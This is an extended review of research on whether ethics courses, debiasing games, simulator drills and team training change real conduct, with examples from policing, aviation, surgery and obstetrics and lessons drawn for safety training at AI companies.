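Corruption is a harder test, because a traffic officer who takes a bribe already knows the rule against it. *Proud to Belong*, by Donna Harris, Oana Borcan and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of ethics training for police officers in Ghana. The training was meant to revive officers' motivation to serve the public and to give them a shared identity as "agents of change". Of Rest's four components, it targeted intending more than noticing or judging. Twenty months later, trained officers expressed less tolerance of unethical conduct on the job and cheated less in a game in which cheating paid.

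An effect that lasts twenty months is impressive for a short course. But officers may behave differently in a game than at the roadside, and those who remember an integrity course may guess what an integrity game is for. The researchers also had administrative records for some districts, which were consistent with better conduct in the field, at least in the short run. The result is encouraging, though less secure than it would be with a full set of records.

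Edward Chang and colleagues tested brief online diversity training on 3,016 office workers at a global organisation in 2019. The control group took a similar course on a different topic, which should have cancelled out any benefit from attention alone. The researchers then tracked real decisions for up to 20 weeks, such as which colleagues people chose to mentor informally. Among groups that had been less supportive of women before the training, it improved attitudes but did not change behaviour. It changed some behaviour among groups that had already been strongly supportive.

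This result is a problem for evaluating training by survey, because the people whose answers improved weren't the people whose conduct changed. A safety course might likewise lead sceptical engineers to speak more favourably about safety, while only engineers who already cared and needed a reminder change their test instructions. The course would still be worthwhile, but the company would be wrong about whose conduct it had changed.

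### Courses that made decisions worse

Some ethics courses may do harm. In 2010, Alison Antes and colleagues tested how trainees in existing courses on the responsible conduct of research handled ethical problems, and found that some aspects of their decision-making had deteriorated. Van Loon and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such courses can have both positive and negative effects.

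One explanation is overconfidence. The paper *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* notes that training has in some settings led people to overestimate how well they can handle problems and how ethical they are. Someone with a certificate in spotting hazards may stop looking for them, or may handle one alone when it would be wiser to call a colleague.

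This complicates the table above, because Katsarov and colleagues counted confidence in one's ability to act as part of "behaviour". If a course makes people overconfident, that harm will register as a success on such a measure. Greater confidence is good only if competence rose with it, and a questionnaire about confidence doesn't measure competence.

The same paper describes an experiment that points to a second explanation. Researchers did a short writing exercise meant to make them want to act consistently with their ethical values, then rated practices in the grey area between sound science and fraud. The exercise didn't make them more critical of those practices and, if anything, tended to encourage rationalisation. Someone who has just written about being an ethical scientist may find it easier to justify dropping an awkward data point. This evidence is suggestive at best, because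 the experiment's main hypothesis failed and the explanation rests on the direction of the results.

Marusic and colleagues found no reports of adverse effects in their 31 studies. That is mildly reassuring, but few people who design an ethics course also test whether it does harm. For safety training, the obvious check is whether people get worse at decisions the course didn't cover. A team that has rehearsed stray web forms might check everything else less carefully.

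### Where courses changed conduct

The courses that changed conduct weren't reliably longer or more realistic than those that changed only test scores. An hour of philosophy changed what people chose for lunch, and an exam syllabus apparently changed how advisers treated clients. Whether a course changed conduct seems to depend mostly on what people had to do afterwards and where.

Buying a meal without meat is one of the easiest moral choices to act on. Students can see which meals contain meat, the alternative is on the same menu, and no manager objects. Once students had accepted the argument, little stopped them from acting on it. Many didn't accept it or didn't act, so meat purchases fell by only an eighth. Most safety decisions at an AI developer are harder in all of these ways. The hazard may be hidden in otherwise routine instructions, and acting on it can mean delaying other people's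 work.

The securities exam also had less effect at firms where misconduct was common, although the content was the same everywhere. A course can give people a reason to behave well, but their colleagues influence them every day. An AI company could gauge whether its course will work by looking at what happened to the last person who delayed a launch.

People could fail the exam, unlike most compliance courses, and they had to study because their licence depended on it. The revised Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires no such exam. I would be wary of attributing the result to the stakes, since both versions of the exam had them and only the content differed. But the result applies to content that people had a strong reason to learn, and may not carry over to content they click through.

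None of these conduct studies tested scenario-based training as such; they tested readings, talks, an exam and an online module. The evidence that working through a dilemma in person is more effective than discussing it comes almost entirely from test scores. Adding realism to a course that already changes conduct may make it change conduct more, but the ethics literature contains no experiment that compares courses with and without the added realism and then follows people back to work.

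Students in these studies refrained from buying meat and advisers refrained from cheating clients, but safety at work often requires someone to step in and stop what other people are doing. The closest example in these studies is how advisers responded to scandals at their own firms. Kowaleski and colleagues found that advisers who had passed the exam with more ethics were more likely to leave employers that had scandals, and that such departures predicted future scandals. Leaving takes some resolve and probably spared these advisers from taking part in the next scandal, but it isn't escalation, because the firm loses the people most likely to object and the conduct they objected to can continue.

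## Serious games that train judgement

In a debiasing game, players make a mistake themselves, see it scored, learn a rule for avoiding it and try again, whereas an ethics course usually tells people about mistakes others have made. The mistakes in these games are cognitive biases, errors that people tend to make in the same direction each time. In one study, researchers checked whether players also made a better decision days or weeks later, when nobody had told them to watch for bias.

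For safety, the most important of these is probably confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs and to give it too much weight. Suppose an engineer believes that a test environment is cut off from the internet. Reading the logs of tests that ran normally will tend to support that belief, while trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment could disprove it. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests went wrong over whether the environment was cut off from the internet.

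### How a debiasing game works

*Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes* is a detective game in which the player looks for a neighbour who has disappeared after getting caught up in her employer's fraud. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, describe three episodes that all follow the same loop:

1. The player makes judgements on limited evidence, such as how to test a suspicion. Eight of these decisions, spread over the game, tempt the player into confirmation bias.
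2. At the end of the episode, experts explain the biases and how to counter them. They give real examples, such as the intelligence analysts who concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.
3. The player estimates how biased their own choices were, then sees how biased they actually were and how they could have avoided the errors.
4. The player solves practice problems, with immediate feedback on each, and moves on to the next episode.

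In one kind of practice problem, a baker uses margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients, and the cake still turns out well. The player has to find out whether the honey was responsible. The game teaches players to replace only the honey, rather than make the tempting mistake of keeping it and changing something else. An engineer who thinks a new filter has stopped a model's bad behaviour could apply the same rule by switching off only the filter in a safe test and checking whether the behaviour returns.

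Ethics courses can leave people overconfident. The third step addresses this danger because players who thought they had been careful see a list of their own errors.

### Games compared with videos

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which people in Pittsburgh were randomly assigned to play a game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video about the same biases. The first experiment used the game *Missing*, and the second a sequel that covers three other biases. Participants took tests before the training, straight after it, and online 8 or 12 weeks later. About 240 people finished the laboratory session in each experiment, and four-fifths of them completed the online test.

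| Fall in bias scores | Game, straight after | Game, at the later test | Video, straight after | Video, at the later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (later test at 8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment (later test at 12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

The game reduced bias more than the video did, although its lead in the second experiment was small by the later test. But the video was better at teaching people to recognise biases and tell them apart. When tested on this straight after the first experiment's training, viewers scored 69 out of 100 and players scored 59. A company that chose its training by quiz results would have picked the video, even though it reduced bias less.

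It isn't clear what gave the game its advantage. The game lasted twice as long as the video, included practice and personal feedback, and taught some rules of logic and statistics that the video left out. Morewedge and colleagues suspect the practice and feedback, but they didn't test these separately.

There was also no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes later experiments by Rhodes and colleagues that included a group who watched an unrelated video. That group was also less biased eight weeks later, but it improved less than the players did. In a second experiment by the same team, none of the games still outperformed the training video after 12 weeks.

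Morewedge and colleagues' most encouraging result is that players of *Missing* also improved on errors the game doesn't cover. Their test included six forms of confirmation bias, of which the game taught only three. Eight weeks later, players had improved on their own earlier scores by *d* = 0.65 for the untaught forms and 0.24 for the taught ones. The gain on the untaught forms looks like good evidence that the lesson generalises, though it's odd that it was the larger of the two, and some of it may again come from retaking the test.

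### The racing case

Sellier and colleagues then tested whether *Missing* affected an apparently unrelated decision. They used a business-school case called "Carter Racing", which copies the structure of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in 1986.

Each student leads a motor-racing team and has to decide whether to race today. Withdrawing has a large, certain cost. The engine has failed in some earlier races and another failure would be expensive, but the story and the payoffs make racing look attractive. One graph shows the temperature at each race in which the engine failed, with no clear pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the races without a failure. Students who want to race may stop after the first graph, but a student who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail at today's low temperature.

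The researchers offered the game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, in sessions over a 20-day period. The students also met the case in one of their ordinary classes. The case wasn't on the syllabus, different staff ran the game and the class, and nobody mentioned a connection. The analysis covered 290 students. Among those who hadn't played the game before meeting the case in class, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had.

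So about 13 more students in every hundred made the right decision after a game lasting an hour and a half, which is a good return on the time. It also means that most of the trained students still raced. (The published article describes the trained students as 29% less likely to race, but the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the journal's website gives 19%, which fits the raw figures. Korteling and colleagues misread the 19% as the share of students who transferred the lesson.)

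The effect may have lasted for weeks. Of the students who had played at least 43 days before the case, 63% raced, compared with 57% of those who had played within the previous 11 days. The group with the longer gap had only 57 students, too few to establish whether the effect had begun to fade.

Students picked their own sessions, so the more careful ones may have trained first. The trained group scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues checked for this by comparing only students who played within a day before or after the case, since these students should be much alike. Among them, half of the trained students raced, compared with 86% of the untrained. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, though the comparison includes only 50 people and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

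A bigger problem is that the right answer was to withdraw. Any training that made students more timid would have produced the same result, because the case had no way of counting false alarms. Sellier and colleagues considered this explanation and found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that this did not explain the training's effect.

However, the students' written reasons make it less clear that their judgement improved. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but they didn't give significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature. If the game had taught them to search for the hidden danger, more of them would probably have written about the cold. They seem to have become less eager to argue for racing, which is useful but isn't the same as noticing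 the hazard. A second case in which the data favoured racing would have helped to show whether they judged better or were just more cautious in general.

Korteling and colleagues suspect that players learn the "trick" of looking for evidence against a hypothesis when someone presents one, but keep their broader habit of favouring what they already believe. Of the 12 studies in their review, only the racing study tested whether the training carried over to a realistic decision in a new setting. They conclude that there is too little evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

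That conclusion seems right, but the "trick" would still be useful. If engineers reliably try to disprove the claim that a system is offline, their employer doesn't need to change how they think. The limitation matters more when nobody has stated a claim to disprove. The engineer who wrote the instructions for the Philadelphia test may never have thought "no form on these pages reaches anyone important", and a rule for testing hypotheses doesn't help with an assumption nobody has noticed.

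Sellier and colleagues call the classroom a field setting, which is a little generous because a student who chooses to race doesn't lose money or upset a manager. They acknowledge in PsyPost's popular account, *Rewiring decision making*, that the finding comes from a single field experiment and needs replication in other domains.

### Results with professionals and in longer courses

Experienced staff might gain less than students, either because they already reason well or because they think they do. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, with people who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government. Their 40-minute session combined a short lecture on biases with a group exercise on the Carter Racing case, this time used for training rather than testing.

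The 56 analysts with usable answers showed less confirmation bias than a comparison group of master's students, even on questions outside the analysts' field. Both groups improved by similar amounts. This is some evidence that training can help experts, but the study had no untrained control group, and the researchers tested participants only immediately afterwards, with questionnaires. The results don't show whether the analysts' next risk assessment was any better.

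Trials with control groups suggest that the typical effect is modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants in educational settings. The average effect across the 41 studies that could be combined was 0.26 on a scale equivalent to *d*. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods, and Swaryandini and colleagues leave open whether the gains carry over to real decisions.

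Much longer training may do better. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, compared students whose philosophy classes included a semester of training in reasoning with students whose classes did not. The training reduced four of the targeted biases by more than *d* = 0.80, and the effects lasted up to 16 months. It didn't reduce the gambler's fallacy (for example, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely). Few employers would give staff a semester, but they could spread practice over several months instead of buying a single session. Korteling and colleagues also found some support for repetition in the game studies. Playing twice reduced bias more than playing once in three of the four studies they count as comparing the two.

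### Forecasts that can be checked

Forecasting allows a stricter test of judgement, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events around the world, and a randomly chosen group took a short online course first. The course wasn't a game, but it taught similar habits, such as starting from how often comparable events have happened and looking for evidence on both sides.

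The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. In its simplest form, for a single yes-or-no question, this is:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A confident mistake therefore raises the score far more than a cautious one, but always answering 50% gives a mediocre score of 0.25.

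The course took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. The gain is small but unusually credible, because participants were judging real events and couldn't have improved their scores just by being more cautious. The result is relevant to weighing hazards but not to noticing them, because the tournament's organisers supplied the questions.

AI teams could use the same scoring method. Calling a test "probably fine" is too vague to be clearly wrong, but an engineer who puts the chance of an outside complaint at 2% can learn by comparing a hundred such estimates with what happened. This works for frequent, minor problems, although a team would wait a very long time for feedback on its estimates of catastrophes.

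### What research on games in general has measured

Two older meta-analyses cover a much wider range of games. Traci Sitzmann's 2011 analysis combined 65 samples of people who had learned from computer simulation games. They scored 11% higher on factual knowledge, 14% higher on knowledge of procedures and 9% higher on retention than people who had not used the games. The largest difference, 20%, was in their confidence that they could do the task.

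People learned more from games than from passive instruction, but less than from other active methods. A company might therefore get similar results from a well-run exercise on paper, which would cost much less than developing a game.

In 2013, Pieter Wouters and colleagues compared serious games with conventional teaching and found that games had an average advantage of *d* = 0.29 for learning and 0.36 for retention. They didn't find that games were significantly more motivating, although motivation is a common argument for buying them. Games worked better alongside other teaching, as Sitzmann also found.

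These headline results measure learning, confidence and motivation, not behaviour at work. Tripathi and Kapralos (2026), in *AI-Enabled Serious Games*, still describe evidence of transfer beyond the training environment as inconsistent. They also warn that more realistic graphics don't reliably improve learning and can distract people from the content. They are interested in using AI to vary scenarios and tailor feedback, which would at least stop players from memorising the answers, but they note there is little evidence yet on long-term results.

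### A session of *Intelligence Rising*

Games about AI strategy put players in charge of a company or a country. The best documented is *Intelligence Rising*, which researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University developed for present and future decision-makers. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) describes how the game works and what its facilitators have seen.

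A typical session has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams run the governments of the United States and China, and the other two run technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Sessions usually last about four hours, and each turn covers two years, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the game began.

On each turn, a team divides its research effort among AI technologies and chooses up to two other actions, which can be almost anything. For example, the team playing Microsoft might sign a treaty against risky research and secretly continue that research. Teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out what happens, rolling dice where the result is uncertain, and updates each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

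Crises come from the players' moves and from the game itself. New AI products cause problems such as mass unemployment, and a US election every second turn can bring in a president who abandons earlier agreements. China may blockade Taiwan's chip exports, which slows American research. A measure of global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and often drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. If a team builds an AI powerful enough to transform society, the team has to decide whether to deploy it, and a dice roll usually determines whether the system is safe.

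The three lead facilitators reviewed 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, including four for AI companies. Companies in the games usually raced one another. They often persuaded governments early on that safety mattered, then cut corners on safety in the last turns. In almost every game, facilitators explicitly gave the deploying team the option to delay, but no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Some groups paused development earlier, and those games tended to end better.

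In at least 39 of the games, some of the players had expert knowledge of AI, and many knew about its risks. They seem to have noticed the hazard, understood how serious it was and gone ahead anyway. An evaluation engineer with a report due tonight faces similar pressure on a smaller scale. But the players were acting as company executives in a game with conditions for winning, so their choices may reflect how they think such executives behave, and a player who deployed in the game might still argue for delay at work.

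### Why the facilitators' observations are not evidence of better decisions

Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that the game can greatly change what players think about AI and that it teaches them humility about their plans. They present these as impressions from talking to players during and immediately after games. Three of them helped design the game and also ran the sessions. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They didn't follow up with players back at work or compare them with similar people who hadn't played.

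*Intelligence Rising* also gives different feedback from *Missing*, where each practice problem has a right answer. Dice rolls affect the results in *Intelligence Rising*, so a reckless team can do better than a careful one. People tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, so a lucky player could learn the wrong lesson unless the debrief evaluates decisions separately from the rolls.

CSER describes surveys of participants before and after the game and promises publications based on them. An earlier version of the facilitators' paper, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), lists an evaluation by Mani and colleagues as forthcoming, and the 2025 version also describes plans to publish results from surveys and interviews. Such surveys could provide stronger evidence than the facilitators' impressions. They would still mainly measure what players believe and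 how they think they have changed, unless the researchers also study players' later decisions.

It would help to know this before companies book many sessions, because the game is hard to shorten. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, Ross Gruetzemacher says the team spent a lot of time trying to shorten it and "it just doesn't work". Even the abbreviated game takes about three hours. That may be reasonable for executives who decide whether to release a model, but most engineers would probably gain more from a game about their own product's next release.

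The best-documented changes of mind are the facilitators' own. After running 15 to 20 games each, they report that they worry more about a military conflict over AI and are more accepting of the idea that China might "win" the race. They may well be right on both points, but they reached these views partly by watching a simulation whose rules they had written, in which they had deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected. A vivid game can change people's minds even if its assumptions are wrong.

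## Simulators, emergency drills and training to speak up

Airlines and hospitals can judge training by more concrete outcomes than quiz scores or changes in opinion, such as whether a crew lands a damaged aircraft or a patient survives an operation. Research in both fields provides good evidence that practice changes what people do in an exercise, but the evidence that it prevents deaths is more mixed.

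### Crew resource management

In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain worked on a problem with the landing gear. The first officer and the flight engineer knew the fuel was running low and said so, but neither pressed the point hard enough to make the captain land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

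NASA held a workshop on this kind of accident in 1979, and airlines then developed courses in crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to use all the people and information available to them. The courses cover leading a team, dividing up work, keeping track of what is happening, and challenging a colleague who is making a mistake. The US Navy's version covers seven skills, including assertiveness, and instructors assess naval aviators on them during a real or simulated flight.

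Some CRM courses also bring together people who rarely train with each other. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* describes a New Zealand study in which flight attendants and pilots worked out together how to handle in-flight emergencies. The joint sessions improved their understanding of each other's roles and helped break down barriers between them, though the researchers relied on an attitude questionnaire. An AI incident can require engineers, lawyers and press officers who have never met to work together, so joint exercises may be worth copying.

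Hospitals adopted CRM from aviation. O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, combined 20 evaluations from acute care, such as surgery and emergency medicine. Their results fit Kirkpatrick's four levels:

| Level | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Participants' ratings of the course | 4.25 out of 5 |
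| Learning | Knowledge | *d* = 1.05 |
| Learning | Attitudes | *d* = 0.22 |
| Behaviour | Teamwork and other conduct | *d* = 1.25 |
| Results | Patients' outcomes | Too little evidence |

The effect on behaviour is very large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person scored higher than about 89% of untrained people. But behaviour scores in this field often come from observers who watch a team in a simulator soon after the course and look for the habits it taught. O'Dea and colleagues found too little evidence of long-term effects and called for more robust research designs.

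Attitudes hardly changed, unlike in the diversity training for office workers, where they improved among people whose behaviour stayed the same. Perhaps most clinicians already agreed that teamwork matters and only lacked practice at it. In a 2008 meta-analysis, Paul O'Connor and colleagues instead found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. The general finding that CRM changes behaviour is therefore more reliable than any single figure in the table.

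The evidence that CRM prevents crashes is less clear. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 evaluations from aviation, medicine and other fields and concluded that the training's true impact was still unknown. Fatal airline crashes are rare, and airlines introduced CRM while manufacturers were also improving aircraft and warning systems. CRM may have contributed to the long fall in crashes, but crashes would probably have fallen to some extent without it.

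### Emergencies that pilots did not expect

Airline pilots must regularly handle emergencies in a simulator to keep flying. In 2013, NASA psychologist Steve Casner and pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether these skills still work when an emergency looks unfamiliar. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots through a stall (a loss of lift, usually because the aircraft is flying too slowly or with its nose too high), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off.

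*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a study of 18 pilots. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented the way they had practised them in training. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots hadn't practised, many struggled or made critical errors.

The pilots remembered how to recover from a stall but had trouble recognising one that didn't begin as it does in training. Geven attributes this to routine drills, which leave out practice in recognising the many forms an emergency can take. In terms of Rest's model, the drills trained pilots to act but did little to train them to notice.

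In 2009, when the stall warning went off in a Colgan Air aircraft near Buffalo, New York, the captain pulled the nose up, although pilots learn to lower it. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

An AI company can easily make the same mistake with its drills. A team that passes a pre-announced incident exercise every year could still miss a real incident that begins as one odd line in a log.

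Casner advises varying the practice and sometimes taking people by surprise. In 2018, researchers at the Dutch institute TNO and Delft University of Technology tested this on 20 airline pilots in a flight simulator. They assigned most of the pilots to two groups at random, then moved three to keep the groups balanced. The simulator behaved like a small twin-propeller aircraft that few of the pilots knew well.

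Both groups practised the same faults, a failed engine and a failed rudder, for about 30 minutes over 14 short runs. One group knew what would fail and repeated each fault several times in a row. The other group faced the faults in a mixed order, on different sides of the aircraft, at different moments and in different winds. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and they learned what it was after their first attempt.

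They had to grasp that if one engine fails and the aircraft is flying too slowly, adding power is the natural response but makes the aircraft roll more. The working engine pushes its side of the aircraft forward and lifts that wing. The pilot can counter this with the controls, but at low speed they become too weak.

In the final test, an engine and the rudder failed on the same flight, and the pilots had to work out how to land with these faults, which they hadn't practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with only two of the ten with predictable practice. Four others in the predictable-practice group lost control, and three of that group had responded to the roll by adding power.

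During practice, pilots in the varied group had taken longer to identify the faults, so an instructor who judged the two courses by how smoothly the sessions ran would probably have chosen the predictable one. Satisfaction scores wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the groups enjoyed their practice about equally.

Each group had only ten pilots, so the true benefit could be much smaller than the measured benefit. The test also came shortly after practice, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts.

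The pilots also faced an unrelated surprise, an airspeed indicator whose reading gradually fell below the true speed. Varied practice made no detectable difference to how they handled it. The practice seems to have taught them how an aircraft behaves with uneven power, which helped whenever that was the problem, but it did not make them better at handling surprises in general. Similarly, practice with stray web forms, emails and calendar invitations might prepare AI staff for a new way a model can contact strangers, but it probably wouldn't help them notice that someone had stolen the model's weights.

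Pilots also vary in how they react to surprise, so a team's average score could hide one person who freezes. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* recommends practice with unexpected events too, and suggests that airlines consider individual differences when selecting and training pilots.

### Surgical teams and deaths after operations

Evidence on deaths is easier to collect in surgery than in aviation, because operations are common and more people die after them than in airline crashes. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, began introducing team training nationwide in 2006. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Neily, Mills and colleagues used records of 182,409 operations to compare 74 hospitals that had trained with 34 that had not yet done so.

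Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another over safety risks and to hold checklist-guided briefings before each operation and debriefings after it. The programme's staff interviewed and coached each team by telephone four times over the following year.

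Deaths within 30 days of an operation fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, deaths per 1,000 operations fell from 17 to 14 in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 in the others. If the whole difference came from the programme, a day's training and some telephone calls saved about two lives per 1,000 operations.

However, the trained and untrained hospitals ended with the same death rate. The trained hospitals improved more partly because they started with a higher rate, and hospitals that have had an unusually bad year tend to do better the next year whatever they change. To account for this, Neily and colleagues compared hospitals with similar starting rates. The fall in deaths was still about 50% larger in the trained hospitals, although the margin of error runs from 10% to 107%.

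Matching can't remove every difference. The order of training wasn't random. Regional directors ranked their preferred dates by how ready their hospitals were, so the hospitals that trained first may have been the ones most likely to improve anyway.

Two further results support the programme. Deaths fell by another 0.5 per 1,000 operations for every quarter that a hospital took part, and hospitals that reported more briefings had fewer deaths. Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011), in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, later found that complications had fallen too, but their analysis used data from the same programme, so it isn't independent confirmation.

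It is harder to tell what saved the patients. Staff reported learning from briefings, just before the first cut, that a patient was taking a blood thinner or that the team needed other equipment. A briefing can catch such problems even if nobody's judgement has improved, because the checklist requires someone to ask about them.

But a checklist alone may not be enough. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths after 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced surgical checklists. The American hospitals had added team training and a year of coaching, which may explain why their staff used the briefings well. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

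The training day consisted of lectures, group work and videos, with no simulator, so the result is better evidence for teamwork training combined with a new routine than for realistic scenarios. To copy this approach, an AI company would need to change how its teams start a risky test, as well as send them on a course.

### Obstetric drills in Bristol and Scotland

Emergencies during birth provide a more direct test of drills. Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training (PROMPT) began at Southmead Hospital in Bristol, where midwives, obstetricians and anaesthetists rehearse emergencies together on the ward. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, a 2025 review, lists 14 modules, including severe bleeding, sepsis, and shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck after the head is born.

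Such drills can be realistic without being expensive. *Can a simulation-based training program impact the use of evidence based routine practices at birth?* describes PRONTO, a similar programme in Mexico that stages emergencies in real delivery rooms where possible. An actress, often a member of the hospital's staff, plays the mother and wears a birth simulator called PartoPants.

In 2006 Tim Draycott and colleagues compared births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol before and after it introduced the training in 2000. They used the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10. The number of babies who scored 6 or less five minutes after birth fell from 87 to 45 per 10,000, and brain injuries linked to a lack of oxygen fell from 27 to 14 per 10,000. In a later study, the share of babies injured at birth after shoulder dystocia fell from 9.3% to 2.3%.

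A larger trial called THISTLE then tested the programme in 12 Scottish maternity units. *THISTLE* (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, 2017) describes the design, in which units start the training at different times in a random order. Staff from each unit attended a PROMPT course and then ran the training for colleagues in their own unit.

The team's 2020 results, covering about 87,000 births, did not reproduce the gains from Bristol. The share of babies with an Apgar score below 7 rose from 1.32% before the training to 1.59% after it. The rate had been rising anyway, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the odds of a low score were 21% lower with training. But the margin of error ran from 37% lower to 1% higher, so the result wasn't statistically significant. They concluded that PROMPT, as the units had implemented it, had no effect on low scores.

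That conclusion is a little too strong, because the trial's result is consistent with anything from no benefit to quite a large one. It does rule out an effect close to the halving in Bristol, at least for this measure. The result is also more credible because several of the researchers had worked on PROMPT or for the charity that promotes it, and would presumably have preferred to find a benefit.

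Part of the gap probably arises because the researchers compared the Bristol hospital with its own past and had no control group, so other improvements in care may account for some of the gains. Hospitals are also more likely to write about their courses when their results improve sharply.

But the training itself also differed. In Bristol, the course's designers taught their own colleagues, and nearly everyone on the ward took part. In Scotland, local trainers who had learned the course from others had to fit it around their normal work. Two of the 12 units never implemented the programme, and the researchers acknowledged that introducing it at scale had been harder than they expected.

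Training for one specific emergency may work without changing a broad outcome measure much. A baby can have a low Apgar score for many reasons that no drill will change, but injury after shoulder dystocia depends much more directly on what staff do with their hands in the next few minutes.

Lack of room for improvement is a less convincing explanation, because low scores were more common in Scotland before the training than they had been in Bristol. However, the two studies may have counted births slightly differently.

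The 2025 review of PROMPT found that labour-ward training in general has mostly been effective, but has sometimes made no difference and has sometimes been followed by worse outcomes. It therefore treats monitoring of outcomes as mandatory. AI companies should expect similar variation. If one team's enthusiastic safety lead runs an exercise and reports excellent results, that doesn't show how well it will work when forty other teams run it from slides and a facilitator's guide.

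### Safe behaviour and injuries in industry

Research on factories, farms and building sites covers a wider range of training. In 2006 Michael Burke and colleagues combined 95 studies of almost 21,000 workers. They sorted the training by how much it required of the learner, from lectures, videos and pamphlets up to courses where people watched a correct example, practised it themselves and discussed what they were doing.

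The most engaging training methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging at teaching knowledge and skills. Accidents and injuries also fell more as training became more engaging. These results support scenarios and drills less strongly than they seem to, because many of the studies did not assign workers to training at random. Employers that pay for hands-on training may also be more likely to repair their machines, which could itself reduce accidents.

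In 2012, Lynda Robson and colleagues applied a stricter standard, including only randomised trials, and found 22. They found strong evidence that training improves safety behaviour, such as the use of protective equipment, but insufficient evidence of its effect on injuries and illness. They also found too little evidence that more engaging training changed behaviour more than less engaging training.

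The two reviews conflict less than they appear to. Injuries are much rarer than unsafe habits, so a trial large enough to detect a change in how people lift boxes may be far too small to detect a change in back injuries. Burke and colleagues could examine injuries because they included weaker studies.

Training may also improve behaviour without reducing injuries. A worker who always wears gloves can still lose a finger in a machine without a guard. Robson and colleagues recommended that employers keep training their staff but not expect large effects on health from training alone. Likewise, a good course may make an AI company's engineers more careful, but the company could still have an incident because a testing partner left the environment connected to the internet. If a company can block a dangerous connection, it should do so first and then train people for the hazards that remain.

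### Why a phrase for objecting may not lead to an objection

The crew in Portland noticed the fuel was running low but didn't object forcefully, and courses have tried to fix this by giving people words to use. CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals and doctors against malpractice claims, recommends several formulas to operating teams. One is CUS, where a person says "I'm concerned", then "I'm uncomfortable", then "this is a safety issue". Another is advocacy plus inquiry, where the speaker states what they see and then asks what the colleague is thinking.

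The idea is sensible because junior staff often hint at a problem, and a busy surgeon may miss the hint. If everyone in the theatre knows the formula, the surgeon should also recognise it as a warning rather than as rudeness.

Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, tested a 50-minute workshop on speaking up with experienced anaesthetists from five institutions in Boston, who were all attending a compulsory course on crisis management. The researchers randomly chose 35 to take the workshop before a simulated operation and 36 to take it afterwards. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each created a problem that called for an objection.

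The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three situations, even though conditions favoured the workshop. It was part of the same course as the test, and no real patient or career was at risk. The workshop probably had no dramatic effect, but the trial was so small that it would more likely than not have missed an increase from, say, 40% to 60% in the share of anaesthetists who objected.

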